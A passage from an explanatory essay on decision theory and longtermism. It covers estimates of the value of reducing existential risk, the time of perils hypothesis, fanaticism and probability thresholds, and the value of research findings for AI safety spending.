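| 10 | 0.2v | 1.4v | 13v |
| 20 | 0.06v | 0.2v | 1.5v |
| 50 | 0.05v | 0.05v | 0.05v |

The hypothesis gives large values only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. The person who has to survive only a weekend should put a lot of effort into it. The person who has to survive a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

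If the time of perils is short, larger risks also deserve more attention, as we would ordinarily expect, but only up to a point. The main term in the value of a proportional cut in risk is proportional to r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which is largest when r = 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher estimate of r makes the cut more valuable until r reaches 50%. If it lasts ten centuries, a higher estimate makes the cut less valuable once r passes 10%.

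Thorstad considers three reasons to expect existential risk to fall from 20% to 0.01%, and finds none of them convincing. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, with Ord listing collective virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that many countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. If all countries acted as one, each of these would be looking after at most twenty times as many people as it does now, which might make it care twenty times as much about existential risk, but the risk would have to fall by a factor of 2,000.

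The second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and safety matters more, so it should eventually spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He mainly objects that the model attributes the risk to consumption, when most of the danger that worries people comes from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. The model also describes what a society would do if it spent optimally, but governments have underfunded prevention so far.

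Space settlement is the third. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 this century, a tiny part of his 1 in 6 total. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a hostile AI that already controlled the Earth. Settlements in distant star systems might be safer, but they are many millennia away.

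He sets aside a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could itself end the danger by managing all the other risks. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, gives this possibility considerable weight. It also distinguishes dangers that recur, such as nuclear war, from dangers humanity faces only once. The arrival of AI far more capable than people might kill everyone, but if it doesn't, that risk may not return. The reply suggests a credence of 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and describes this as a subjective judgement. How much credence the hypothesis deserves is part of the general question of how to assess small probabilities.

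The same reply objects to using a single rate of risk. The Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that this rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Nearly all of that average comes from the lower rate, and this would be true even if the lower rate deserved much less than half of the credence.

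### Cumulative risk, background risk and population

*Three mistakes* raises further problems for the large estimates of V, mostly without relying on doubts about the time of perils. One problem concerns the period that a risk covers. Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a cut in the total risk of catastrophe over the next billion years. A cut of that size would leave humanity with at least a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, which requires the risk to stay below about 2 in a million in every century. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists give for this century. The seemingly tiny cut therefore requires an enormous reduction in the risk in each century, and people today have little influence over most of those centuries.

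Another problem is that preventing one kind of catastrophe leaves the others in place. In a 2017 study, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of a $250 billion biosecurity programme that would remove 1% of the biological risk in every century. They assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, the programme costs 12.5 cents for each year of life it saves. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% a century, most of it from other causes, and the cost rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in the present century, the cost rises to $250. He puts the cost of the best global health programmes at around $100 for a year of life, so with both corrections the biosecurity programme is the more expensive option.

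The last correction is to the number of people. Bostrom's and similar estimates are of how many people a place could support, but demographers expect far fewer. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below 2 for decades. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if it settles at 1.66 worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. With 30 billion future lives and 8 billion present ones at stake, the $10 billion programme breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 38,000 on the total view, compared with 1 in 8,000 on the present-people view. If these projections are right, the two moral views lead to almost the same conclusion about the programme, and a hundredfold cut to a 1% risk estimate would leave it at about four times the total view's threshold.

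Thorstad thinks that population still matters in the most expansive scenarios, although birth rates could recover and settlers in space might behave differently from people on a crowded planet. He uses a model by Christian Tarsney that compares two ways of spending $1 million. One produces 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. The other raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years and then spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. The second is better only if the later risk of extinction stays below about 1.3% a century. When Thorstad assumes that settlers take about a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, the limit falls to about 0.15%. These limits work in the opposite direction to p*, because a finding that the long-run risk is higher than expected can defeat the case for the precaution.

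### Are a few powers of ten enough?

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts that some of these points lower the value of prevention, but not by enough to undermine the case for it. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of ever being able to reach a state of almost no risk and, after preventing one catastrophe, a 10% chance of surviving all others until then. Prevention is then 100 times less valuable. If the corrections for risk and population each reduce the value by a factor of 100, and an estimate of 10³⁰ future lives has only a 1% chance of being right, 10²⁴ expected lives remain. The $10 billion programme would then break even if it had a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of preventing a catastrophe.

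The calculation is correct, but most of the disagreement is about its first figure, the 10% credence in lasting safety. Thorstad applies a constant risk of 20% a century to a scenario in which humanity fills the Milky Way, which reduces the expected number of lives from 10³⁶ to 4 × 10²⁵, a factor of more than ten billion. With a 10% credence in lasting safety, the number falls only by a factor of ten. Thorstad's models show what follows if the danger never ends, and the reply is right that one should average over the alternatives rather than rely on one model. But the reply still needs some evidence for the 10%, because its estimate is roughly proportional to that figure.

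A commenter on the reply points out that the case for prevention used to depend only on dangerous technology and a large future, but now depends on some technology that could reduce every other risk to nearly zero. People who do not believe in superintelligent AI have less reason to accept that assumption. Another commenter doubts that unlikely futures keep a large expected value as they get bigger, because in everyday life one should expect to receive less when someone promises more.

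### Whether the future is good on balance

So far, this section has counted every future life as adding to V. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint, questions whether anyone can know that the distant future will contain more good than bad. Life expectancy has risen and fewer children die of infectious disease, but the preprint casts doubt on extending such trends over millions of years. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic forecasts fell close to chance about five years out, and climate and population models seldom go much beyond the next century. The estimates of future lives also leave out non-human beings, whose suffering could outweigh human happiness.

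On the strongest version of this view, good and bad futures of any given size are equally likely. Their expected values cancel out, so preventing extinction is worth roughly the lives of the people who would die in it. Even for someone who holds the total view, the threshold for the $10 billion programme then returns to 1 in 8,000, the same as when only present people count.

The cancellation has to be almost perfect, though. Suppose that the future will contain 10¹⁶ lives, and that they are either all as good as a normal life or all equally bad. If the chance that they are good is 50.1%, the expected value still equals that of 20 trillion good lives, and p* is about 1 in 20 million. The preprint mentions that basic principles of human behaviour may favour moral and social progress, which could cause a tilt like this. But if the chance is 49.9%, the total view implies that saving humanity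 does more harm than good, and no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify the programme. A finding that moved someone from one side of 50% to the other would reverse their policy without changing the estimated risk.

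## Whether very small probabilities deserve full weight

On the total view, the $10 billion safety programme can be worth its cost even if it has only about a 1 in a trillion chance of preventing extinction. The second premise of the argument from large stakes is that such a small chance deserves its full weight. Many people would refuse to spend $10 billion on such odds, and some decision theorists think they would be right.

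### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the best-known thought experiment about such odds, which *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to reward him by magic the next day. Pascal maximises expected value, which he measures in happy days of life, with no upper limit. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger values the wallet's contents at one happy day and offers 1,000 quadrillion days in return. The offer is worth 100 days in expectation, a net gain of 99, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

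Pascal mistakenly accepts the same probability for every magical promise the mugger makes, however generous, although he earlier thought a large repayment of money much less likely than a small one. If his confidence had fallen in proportion to the number of days of life on offer, a bigger promise would not have raised the expected gain.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents the puzzle without magic. The mugger wants a pint of beer and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future. He needs only an infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity.

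### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny probability of a large enough gain beats any modest gain that is certain. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, some finite value V is large enough that a chance ε of V, and nothing otherwise, is better than v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is large enough.

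In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Fanaticism implies that the research is the better choice, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

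The argument from large stakes doesn't depend on giving full weight to every probability, however small. A person could give full weight to a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and none to 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. But it is hard to find a reasonable cutoff.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) illustrate this with a series of trades in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket that gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with a probability below 10⁻²¹, and dies that night.

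Beckstead and Thomas call a person reckless if they accept every trade of a slightly lower probability for a much larger prize. Being reckless is nearly the same as being a fanatic. To avoid it, a person must either refuse a trade at some point or deny that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C). Beckstead and Thomas call the refusal timid, because it means that no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability.

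Timidity also has strange results. One way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life come very close to the limit, and a fair coin decides between happy life and misery. One option gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, but adds one second to the misery on tails. The timid person should choose the first option to avoid that extra second, even though neither outcome is unlikely. An upper limit on the total value of the world also makes the value of helping people depend on distant events. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would have trivial value.

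Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept one of two other odd consequences. The first is that their ranking of two gambles may change when every payoff doubles, even though the gambles keep the same structure. The second is that there are two probabilities, arbitrarily close together, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a tiny prize at the higher one.

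In his last objection, Wilkinson imagines someone who rejects fanaticism choosing between a long shot and a safe option, without knowing how much value there was in the ancient civilisation of the Indus Valley. Neither option can affect the past, but if the uncertainty about it is wide enough and has the right shape, a very weak principle of rational choice implies that the long shot is better. Years of archaeology could remove the uncertainty, and the person would then judge that the long shot is no better than the safe option, whatever the archaeologists had found. They can therefore predict, before anyone starts digging, that the research would change their mind. Wilkinson finds this deeply irrational and concludes that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it.

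Not everyone accepts this argument. Russell (2021) examines it and the argument about distant events in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends a related argument about ancient Egypt against Russell's objections. In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences should not be circular, that any outcome could be better or worse, and a minimal version of the rule against choosing an option that is worse in every respect. He thinks this supports only a weak version of fanaticism.

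### The costs of accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks people's dislike of fanaticism is weak evidence against it, because intuitions about small probabilities are often wrong. In one study he cites, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. But fanaticism also has problems that don't rest on intuition.

One example is the St Petersburg gamble, which has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of paying 4, a 1/8 chance of paying 8, and so on without end. Each possible payment adds 1 unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A ticket is then better than any prize it could pay, so a person who had just won a billion units should swap them for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to a problem like this, unless it rejects the even more basic rule that one option is at least as good as another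 if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

They also show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. This is the most extreme form of the argument from large stakes, since research could change that person's choice only by showing definitively that the infinite reward was impossible, not merely by lowering its probability.

Fanaticism can even leave the expected value of the future undefined. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, considers a civilisation that spreads through space in isolated clusters, each of which may found others. The total value could be enormous, and it could be good or bad. If the probabilities of larger and larger futures shrink too slowly, the good part of the sum is infinite and the bad part is infinitely negative, so the stakes V and the break-even probability are both undefined. Wilkinson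 argues that the available evidence plausibly supports a distribution like this, and that even a small credence in it is enough to cause the problem. He thinks a stronger version of expected value theory may solve it. Until someone settles on one, defenders of the argument from large stakes have their own reason to limit the weight given to very small probabilities.

### Discounting thresholds

A discounting threshold is a probability below which people ignore an outcome when they make decisions. In a letter of 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Thorstad's post on Reflective Altruism gives three proposals that are more precise. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested a threshold of about 1 in 100,000, Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton uses 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or 1 in 2 quadrillion.

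Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. As Wilkinson explains the argument, maximising works well for someone who faces the same gamble repeatedly, but nobody lives long enough for gambles with the smallest chances of success to average out. Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, so such gambles can average out across all of them. This reply works better for road safety than for extinction, because a government that funds thousands of road schemes can expect roughly the average result, while humanity has only one chance to survive this century.

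In a different reply, which Thorstad quotes, Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible threshold would undermine the case for longtermism, at least for society as a whole. Driving 500 miles or cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt or a helmet. Their lower bound of 1 in 100,000 for $1 billion of spending on AI risk is ten times Borel's threshold and about equal to Condorcet's. The corresponding figure for a $10,000 gift, 1 in 10 billion, is far below both thresholds but 200,000 times Monton's.

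Whether a probability falls below a threshold depends on whether people assess a single act or a whole policy, which complicates the comparison with seat belts. People normally wear seat belts out of habit rather than deciding on each trip. A person who drives 500,000 miles over a lifetime faces a total risk of about 1 in 1,000, and the habit is much more likely to save the driver's life than wearing the belt on any one trip.

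Which outcomes someone ignores as too unlikely also depends on how finely they describe them. A 50% chance of ten happy years is well above any threshold, but those years could go in a vast number of slightly different ways, each extremely unlikely. Someone who ignored every unlikely outcome would have to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas offer a fix they call tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best, sets aside the extremes at each end whose combined probability is below the threshold, and compares options by the expected value of what remains, using the extremes only to break ties.

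Tail discounting can make the stakes much smaller. A future with 10⁵² lives affects the comparison only if the chance of a future at least that good is above the threshold. Someone who puts that chance at 1 in a million can ignore such a future under Condorcet's threshold but not under Monton's.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold still leads to strange results. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life. Even with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain benefit. Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise way of applying a threshold either brings back fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences. Letting the threshold vary with the context does not help.

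### Tarsney's proposal

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, looks for a less arbitrary line between ordinary gambles and extreme ones. He starts from stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one. Few people would object to a rule against choosing a dominated option.

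On its own, the rule places few limits on choices about long shots. For example, one option might save one life for certain, while another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The first is more likely to save at least one life, but only the second could save more than one. Neither option dominates the other, so the rule permits both.

Tarsney points out that people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about the value their choice doesn't affect. If this background value could lie anywhere in a very wide range, with neighbouring figures about equally likely, then saving one life for certain lifts the world's total to a given target in that range only if the background is exactly one life short. A gamble with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives can do so if the background is anywhere from 1 to 1,000 lives short, so it is about ten times as likely to make the difference.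 If the background probabilities also tail off slowly enough at the extremes, the gamble is more likely to reach every target, and therefore dominates.

The smaller the chance of success, the wider the background uncertainty must be. For one family of bell-shaped distributions with heavy tails, Wilkinson shows that if the prize is large enough, it is enough for the distribution's width to be at least the certain gain divided by the chance of success. At $1 million a life, the $10 billion programme costs as much as 10,000 lives. If the risk from AI is 1%, the programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance of averting extinction, and a width of 100 million lives is enough. If the risk is 1 in a million, the condition requires a width of a trillion lives.

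Tarsney thinks that people who count all the value in the universe really are this uncertain, because they don't know how many inhabited planets there are. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that this requires people to take many long shots with chances as low as 1 in a billion, and probably lower. For the safety programme, that means a risk of 1 in 10 million. At still smaller probabilities, people may either accept or decline a gamble that has the higher expected value. On Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, a policy with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of preventing extinction has an enormous expected value, and Tarsney wants a theory that lets people decline it.

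A drawback of the proposal is that facts that seem irrelevant can matter. When funding AI safety is near the threshold between optional and required, a discovery about how common inhabited planets are could determine whether a government must fund it, even though the government had learned nothing about AI. The proposal also supports the argument from large stakes less if only people alive now count. A government knows roughly how many people are alive now, so it has less background uncertainty, and more long shots are optional for it.

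### Chappell and Thorstad on a 1% chance

Thresholds apply to probabilities that people have already settled on, but Chappell and Thorstad disagree about what the probabilities should be. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. If so, a critic has to show that the scenarios with the largest futures are vanishingly improbable, not just unlikely.

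In a December 2025 post on Reflective Altruism, Thorstad asks what justifies the 1%. The time of perils hypothesis, in the form that supports the largest estimates, combines four claims: existential risk is high now, perhaps 10–20% this century; it will fall within a few centuries; it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude; and it will then stay low for a million or even a billion years. If each claim had a 30% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole hypothesis would have a probability of about 0.8%, close to Chappell's figure. At 10% each, it would be 1 in 10,000. The largest estimates also need further assumptions about population and welfare.

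Thorstad's point that anyone can invent a future with enormous stakes resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager. If a god might reward believers for ever, another might punish them for ever, and someone who counts the first possibility has to explain why the second doesn't cancel it. Thorstad thinks that answering his story of endless Christmas carols requires arguing about which scenario is more plausible, not inventing an equally cheerful future.

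Chappell replied in the comments that his exception for stakes that cancel out already covers such cases, and that he finds dystopias like this much less credible than the time of perils. He is right that an invented bad future cancels a good one only if the two are about equally likely. But the argument then depends on how plausible each scenario is, and judging that requires evidence.

Thorstad's warning against relying on several small probabilities at once is part of a strategy he calls "shedding zeroes", in which he raises a series of doubts that each remove some orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist projects. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, whom he criticises, gives the estimate of 10⁵² future lives a 0.01% chance of being right, which leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives. Three days later, the same blogger argued that anyone unsure about fanaticism should mostly act like a fanatic.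 Thorstad thinks longtermists can make a move like this once, but perhaps not a dozen times. They can make it even fewer times if they also have to show that their projects are *much* better than the alternatives, as Greaves and MacAskill must when they argue that very high stakes outweigh most competing duties.

Bentham's Bulldog gets round the limit, however, by also imagining a 1 in a trillion chance that the future contains on the scale of 2 to the power of a quadrillion happy minds. That number has about 300 trillion digits, so no realistic list of doubts could offset it. As with the mugger's offer, the size of the promise grows much faster than the probability falls. Doubts can offset a fixed estimate such as 10⁵², but not one that someone is free to keep raising, unless a threshold or some other limit excludes the most extreme futures.

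Beckstead and Thomas provide a more careful basis for the suggestion that people who are unsure about fanaticism should act like fanatics. They argue that if people handle uncertainty about moral theories by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory makes them reckless. They present this as a problem for that way of handling uncertainty, and it gives no reason to think that recklessness is true.

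Chappell also said that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1% figure to explain how expected value works to readers who already found such a figure reasonable, not to persuade people who thought the probability negligible. Thorstad's paper had called the case for the time of perils inconclusive, and Chappell thought Thorstad treated this as enough to dismiss the hypothesis. Chappell is right about the logic, since a hypothesis with inconclusive support can still deserve a probability of 1% or 10%.

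How much that matters depends on the credence. In Thorstad's model with a 20% risk every century, a 1% credence that the risk will fall to 0.01% after this century makes a one-percentage-point cut in today's risk about twenty times as valuable. A credence of 1 in 10,000 makes it only about a fifth more valuable. One commenter thought the real dispute was whether the time of perils hypothesis deserves a very low credence, and leaned towards Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000. In this model, the hypothesis stops making much difference at close to that level.

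### When a finding crosses a threshold

Someone who holds the total view would usually support the $10 billion programme at any risk above 1 in 10 billion. With a probability threshold, they may have to reject it even at much higher risks. How much higher depends on which probability has to exceed the threshold. Greaves and MacAskill use the chance that spending averts a catastrophe, while tail discounting starts from the probabilities of the outcomes themselves. If the risk is 1%, extinction has a 1% chance without the programme and a 0.99% chance with it. Tail discounting would count both in full because neither is tiny.

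The table shows the risk of extinction below which each threshold would exclude the programme, which removes 1% of that risk.

| Threshold | If it applies to the chance of averting extinction | If it applies to the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Borel, 1 in a million | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 1 in 20 trillion | 1 in 2 quadrillion |

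Monton's threshold makes no difference here, because on the total view the programme stops being worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 10 billion anyway. Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds make evidence far more important. Without a threshold, the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% would have to fall by a factor of 38 million before someone who holds the total view should reject the programme. If a threshold applies to the chance of averting extinction, a fall by a factor of four is enough with Condorcet's and a factor of 38 with Borel's. The present-people view without a threshold supports the programme down to a risk of 0.0125%, so it is less sensitive to new findings than the total view with Condorcet's threshold.

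That sensitivity can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a study lowers the estimate to 0.09%. The programme would still save 72,000 present lives in expectation, worth $72 billion, but under Condorcet's threshold the government would cancel it because its chance of success would be just under 1 in 100,000. Under the same threshold, the government could also reject every part of a plan that it would accept as a whole. At a risk of 0.5%, the full programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of averting extinction, which is above the threshold. If officials divided it into ten equal projects and assessed each separately, each would have a 1 in 200,000 chance, and none would pass.

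The size of a revision is also a poor guide to whether the government should change course. A fall in the estimate from 2% to 0.2% would leave the programme in place, while a fall from 0.101% to 0.099% would end it. Hardly any estimates of existential risk are precise enough to distinguish the last two figures. A government that used Condorcet's threshold in this way would have a strong reason to pay for better estimates when the risk seemed to be near 0.1%, and much less reason when it seemed near 10%.

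## What a research finding is worth to a decision

The third premise of the argument from large stakes is that a finding matters to policy only if it could change what the policymaker chooses. Decision theorists measure how much a finding matters by its value of information, which is how much better people can expect a decision to turn out if they have the finding before they decide. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes this value as a measure of how much someone should be willing to pay for the finding.

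In 1931, the logician Janina Hosiasson gave the example of a photographer deciding whether to travel to a country town on Sunday to take pictures, which he can do only in fine weather (retold in Torsell, 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). Suppose the trip would earn him $100 on a fine day and lose him $40 on a wet one, and the chance of fine weather is 60%. The trip is worth $44 in expectation, so he should go. With a perfect forecast, he would go only on a fine day and could expect $60. The forecast is therefore worth $16, because it spares him a 40% chance of losing $40.

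That $16 is the expected value of perfect information, meaning the value of removing all uncertainty about a question before deciding. Real research leaves some uncertainty, so $16 is the upper limit on what any study of the question is worth.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of an ideal agent's decision. Torsell sets out the proof by comparing someone who makes a free observation before choosing with someone who chooses straight away. The first person can pick the best option for each possible result, while the second has to pick one option for all of them. Looking first can't be worse in expectation, because the first person could still pick the second person's option whatever the result. It is strictly better unless the same option would be best after every result, in which case the observation is worth nothing. Frank Ramsey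 had already proved much the same thing in a note he never published.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the theorem can fail in strategic settings, where people's actions alter the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about. Nuclear deterrence might be an example. If a country learned that its own retaliation would cause a famine at home, and its rival knew it had learned this, the threat to retaliate would be less credible and an attack might become more likely. Learning from research also takes effort. In a model in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, people spend a little effort processing each new signal about an uncertain fact. After a certain number of signals, the effort of processing another outweighs what they can expect to gain from it.

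Good's result supports the third premise, except in the strategic cases. How much the premise helps the argument from large stakes depends on the government's options.

### A measure the government would take anyway

Suppose a government would adopt a precaution on the evidence it already has. The precaution costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk p, so its expected benefit is pfV, but the government is unsure of p. If it goes ahead without more research, it can expect a net gain of

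E[pfV] − C

where E stands for the expected value. If it could learn p first, it would adopt the precaution only when pfV was greater than C, and could expect

E[max(pfV − C, 0)]

The difference between the two is the expected value of perfect information about the risk:

E[max(C − pfV, 0)]

This can never be more than C, because the research, like the photographer's forecast, can only save the government the cost of something it didn't need.

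Someone who gives 10% credence to a 10% risk of extinction from AI and 90% credence to a risk of 1 in a million has an overall estimate of about 1%, so they should support the $10 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk. If the lower figure were correct, the programme would bring only $80 million of benefit on the present-people view, and the government would save a net $9.92 billion by not funding it. Perfect information about the risk is therefore worth 90% of that saving, or about $8.9 billion.

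On the total view, the programme is worth $100 trillion even at a risk of 1 in a million. The government should go ahead whichever risk figure is correct, so learning the correct one would be worth nothing for this decision. This is the strongest part of the argument from large stakes. When the stakes are high enough to justify a measure at every plausible level of risk, research on the level of risk can't improve the decision to adopt it.

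Even on the present-people view, an imperfect study may be worth much less than $8.9 billion. Suppose a study always gives the all-clear if the risk is 1 in a million, but also gives it 1% of the time if the risk is 10%. The study is worth about $940 million, because cancelling the programme by mistake would forgo an expected $8 trillion. If the rate of false all-clears were above about 1.1%, the study would be worthless, because the government should carry on with the programme whatever it found. With stakes ten times as large, that limit would fall to about 0.1%, so a study has to be more reliable to justify dropping a precaution when more is at stake.

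Waiting for the results can also sacrifice more than the results are worth. If a year's delay lost 2% of the programme's $800 billion expected benefit on the present-people view, that would be $16 billion, nearly twice the value of perfect information. A government in this position should start the programme while the research continues, unless it would lose very little by waiting or most of the money can't be recovered once the programme has begun.

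The limit of C is not always small, though. Suppose the $1 trillion plan also removes 1% of the risk, and the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. On the present-people view, the plan is worth $800 billion in the first case and $2.4 trillion in the second. The average is $1.6 trillion, so the government should adopt the plan, but it would have a 50% chance of losing $200 billion. Learning the true risk before deciding would therefore be worth $100 billion, ten times the cost of the smaller programme. A long pause in AI development could cost far more than $1 trillion in delayed medicines and lost growth, so research on whether a pause was necessary could be worth a great deal.

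The limit also disappears if the government would *not* take the measure on present evidence. Perfect information is then worth E[max(pfV − C, 0)], which grows without limit as V grows. Asteroid defence is an example. Greaves and MacAskill point out that most of its expected cost is in detection, because nobody pays for a deflection mission unless astronomers find an asteroid on a collision course. NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012 and had tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across.

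Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that finding every remaining asteroid more than 10 kilometres across would cost at most another $1.2 billion. The chance that one of them hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would let people remove 5% of that risk. Counting only the benefit of avoiding extinction, these figures make the search worth about $27,000 on the present-people view and about $33 billion on the total view. The search is a very poor research project on the first view but a good one on the second, because more is at stake in extinction on the total view.

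Greaves and MacAskill, two of the leading defenders of strong longtermism, use the same idea to defend it. They treat research as one way that very large stakes can justify spending. Suppose that, on current evidence, no project to improve the far future is better than giving out bed nets, but that more research would very likely reveal one that is much better. Paying for the research could then do more good than giving out bed nets, if governments or donors acted on the results.

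### Choosing between measures

Research can also help a government find out which of several precautions works. Suppose two AI safety programmes cost the same, and the government can afford only one. Exactly one of them works, and it would lower the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points. Experts think there is a 60% chance that the first programme works and a 40% chance that the second does.

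Without more evidence, the government should choose the first programme, which lowers the risk by an average of 1.2 points. If it knew which one worked, it would get the full 2 points. The information is worth the difference of 0.8 points, or 64 million expected lives among the 8 billion people now alive. In general, if the favourite has probability q of being the one that works, and the working programme lowers the risk by d, then perfect information is worth

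(1 − q)dV

This is proportional to V. The table shows the gain at different levels of confidence in the favourite, with 10 quadrillion future lives for the total view.

| Confidence in the favourite | Extra cut in risk | Present lives saved | Lives saved on the total view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 points | 64 million | 80 trillion |
| 90% | 0.2 points | 16 million | 20 trillion |
| 99% | 0.02 points | 1.6 million | 2 trillion |

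Larger stakes raise the value of findings about which programme works, though they lowered the value of findings about the level of risk in the previous case. Even someone who is 99% sure which programme works should spend a lot to check, because a 1% chance of being wrong puts so many lives at risk.

The study could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong. If it identified the right programme 80% of the time, following it would, on average, lower the risk by 1.6 percentage points and save 32 million more lives than choosing without it. But if it were right only 55% of the time, the government should ignore it and stay with the favourite, which has a 60% chance of working.

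By contrast, a finding about the level of risk may not help with this choice. If the risk turned out to be half as high, and the working programme therefore lowered it by 1 point instead of 2, the first programme would still be the better choice. A government that spent its whole research budget on estimating p might learn nothing about which programme to fund.

The gain grows with V only if the government has to choose between the programmes. With stakes this large, it should usually pay for both if it can, and knowing which one worked would then save only the cost of the other, as in the previous case. Findings about what works are therefore most valuable when something other than price prevents the government from doing everything. For instance, there may be too few qualified researchers to staff both programmes, or the policies may be incompatible, like pausing AI development and speeding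 it up.

### Two risks and one budget

The size of the loss has no effect on the choice if one budget could go towards either of two existential risks. Suppose the money would remove a fraction f₁ of a risk p₁ or a fraction f₂ of a risk p₂. The first use is better when

f₁p₁V > f₂p₂V

and V cancels. On Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, the money should go to AI if it would remove the same fraction of either risk. A study that lowered the AI estimate from 10% to 3% would be enough to send it to pandemics instead. That is a fall by a factor of just over three, and it reverses the choice on the total view as well as on the present-people view.

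Someone who sets priorities between causes wrote in an online discussion of AI risk that they would rather have a robust, widely credible estimate of that risk than billions of dollars to reduce it. This makes sense for a person who divides a large budget between several dangers, even if the head of an AI safety programme would learn very little from the same estimate.

V cancels only when the two catastrophes would be equally bad. If one of them is a nuclear war from which humanity could recover, the choice still depends on how much future people count.

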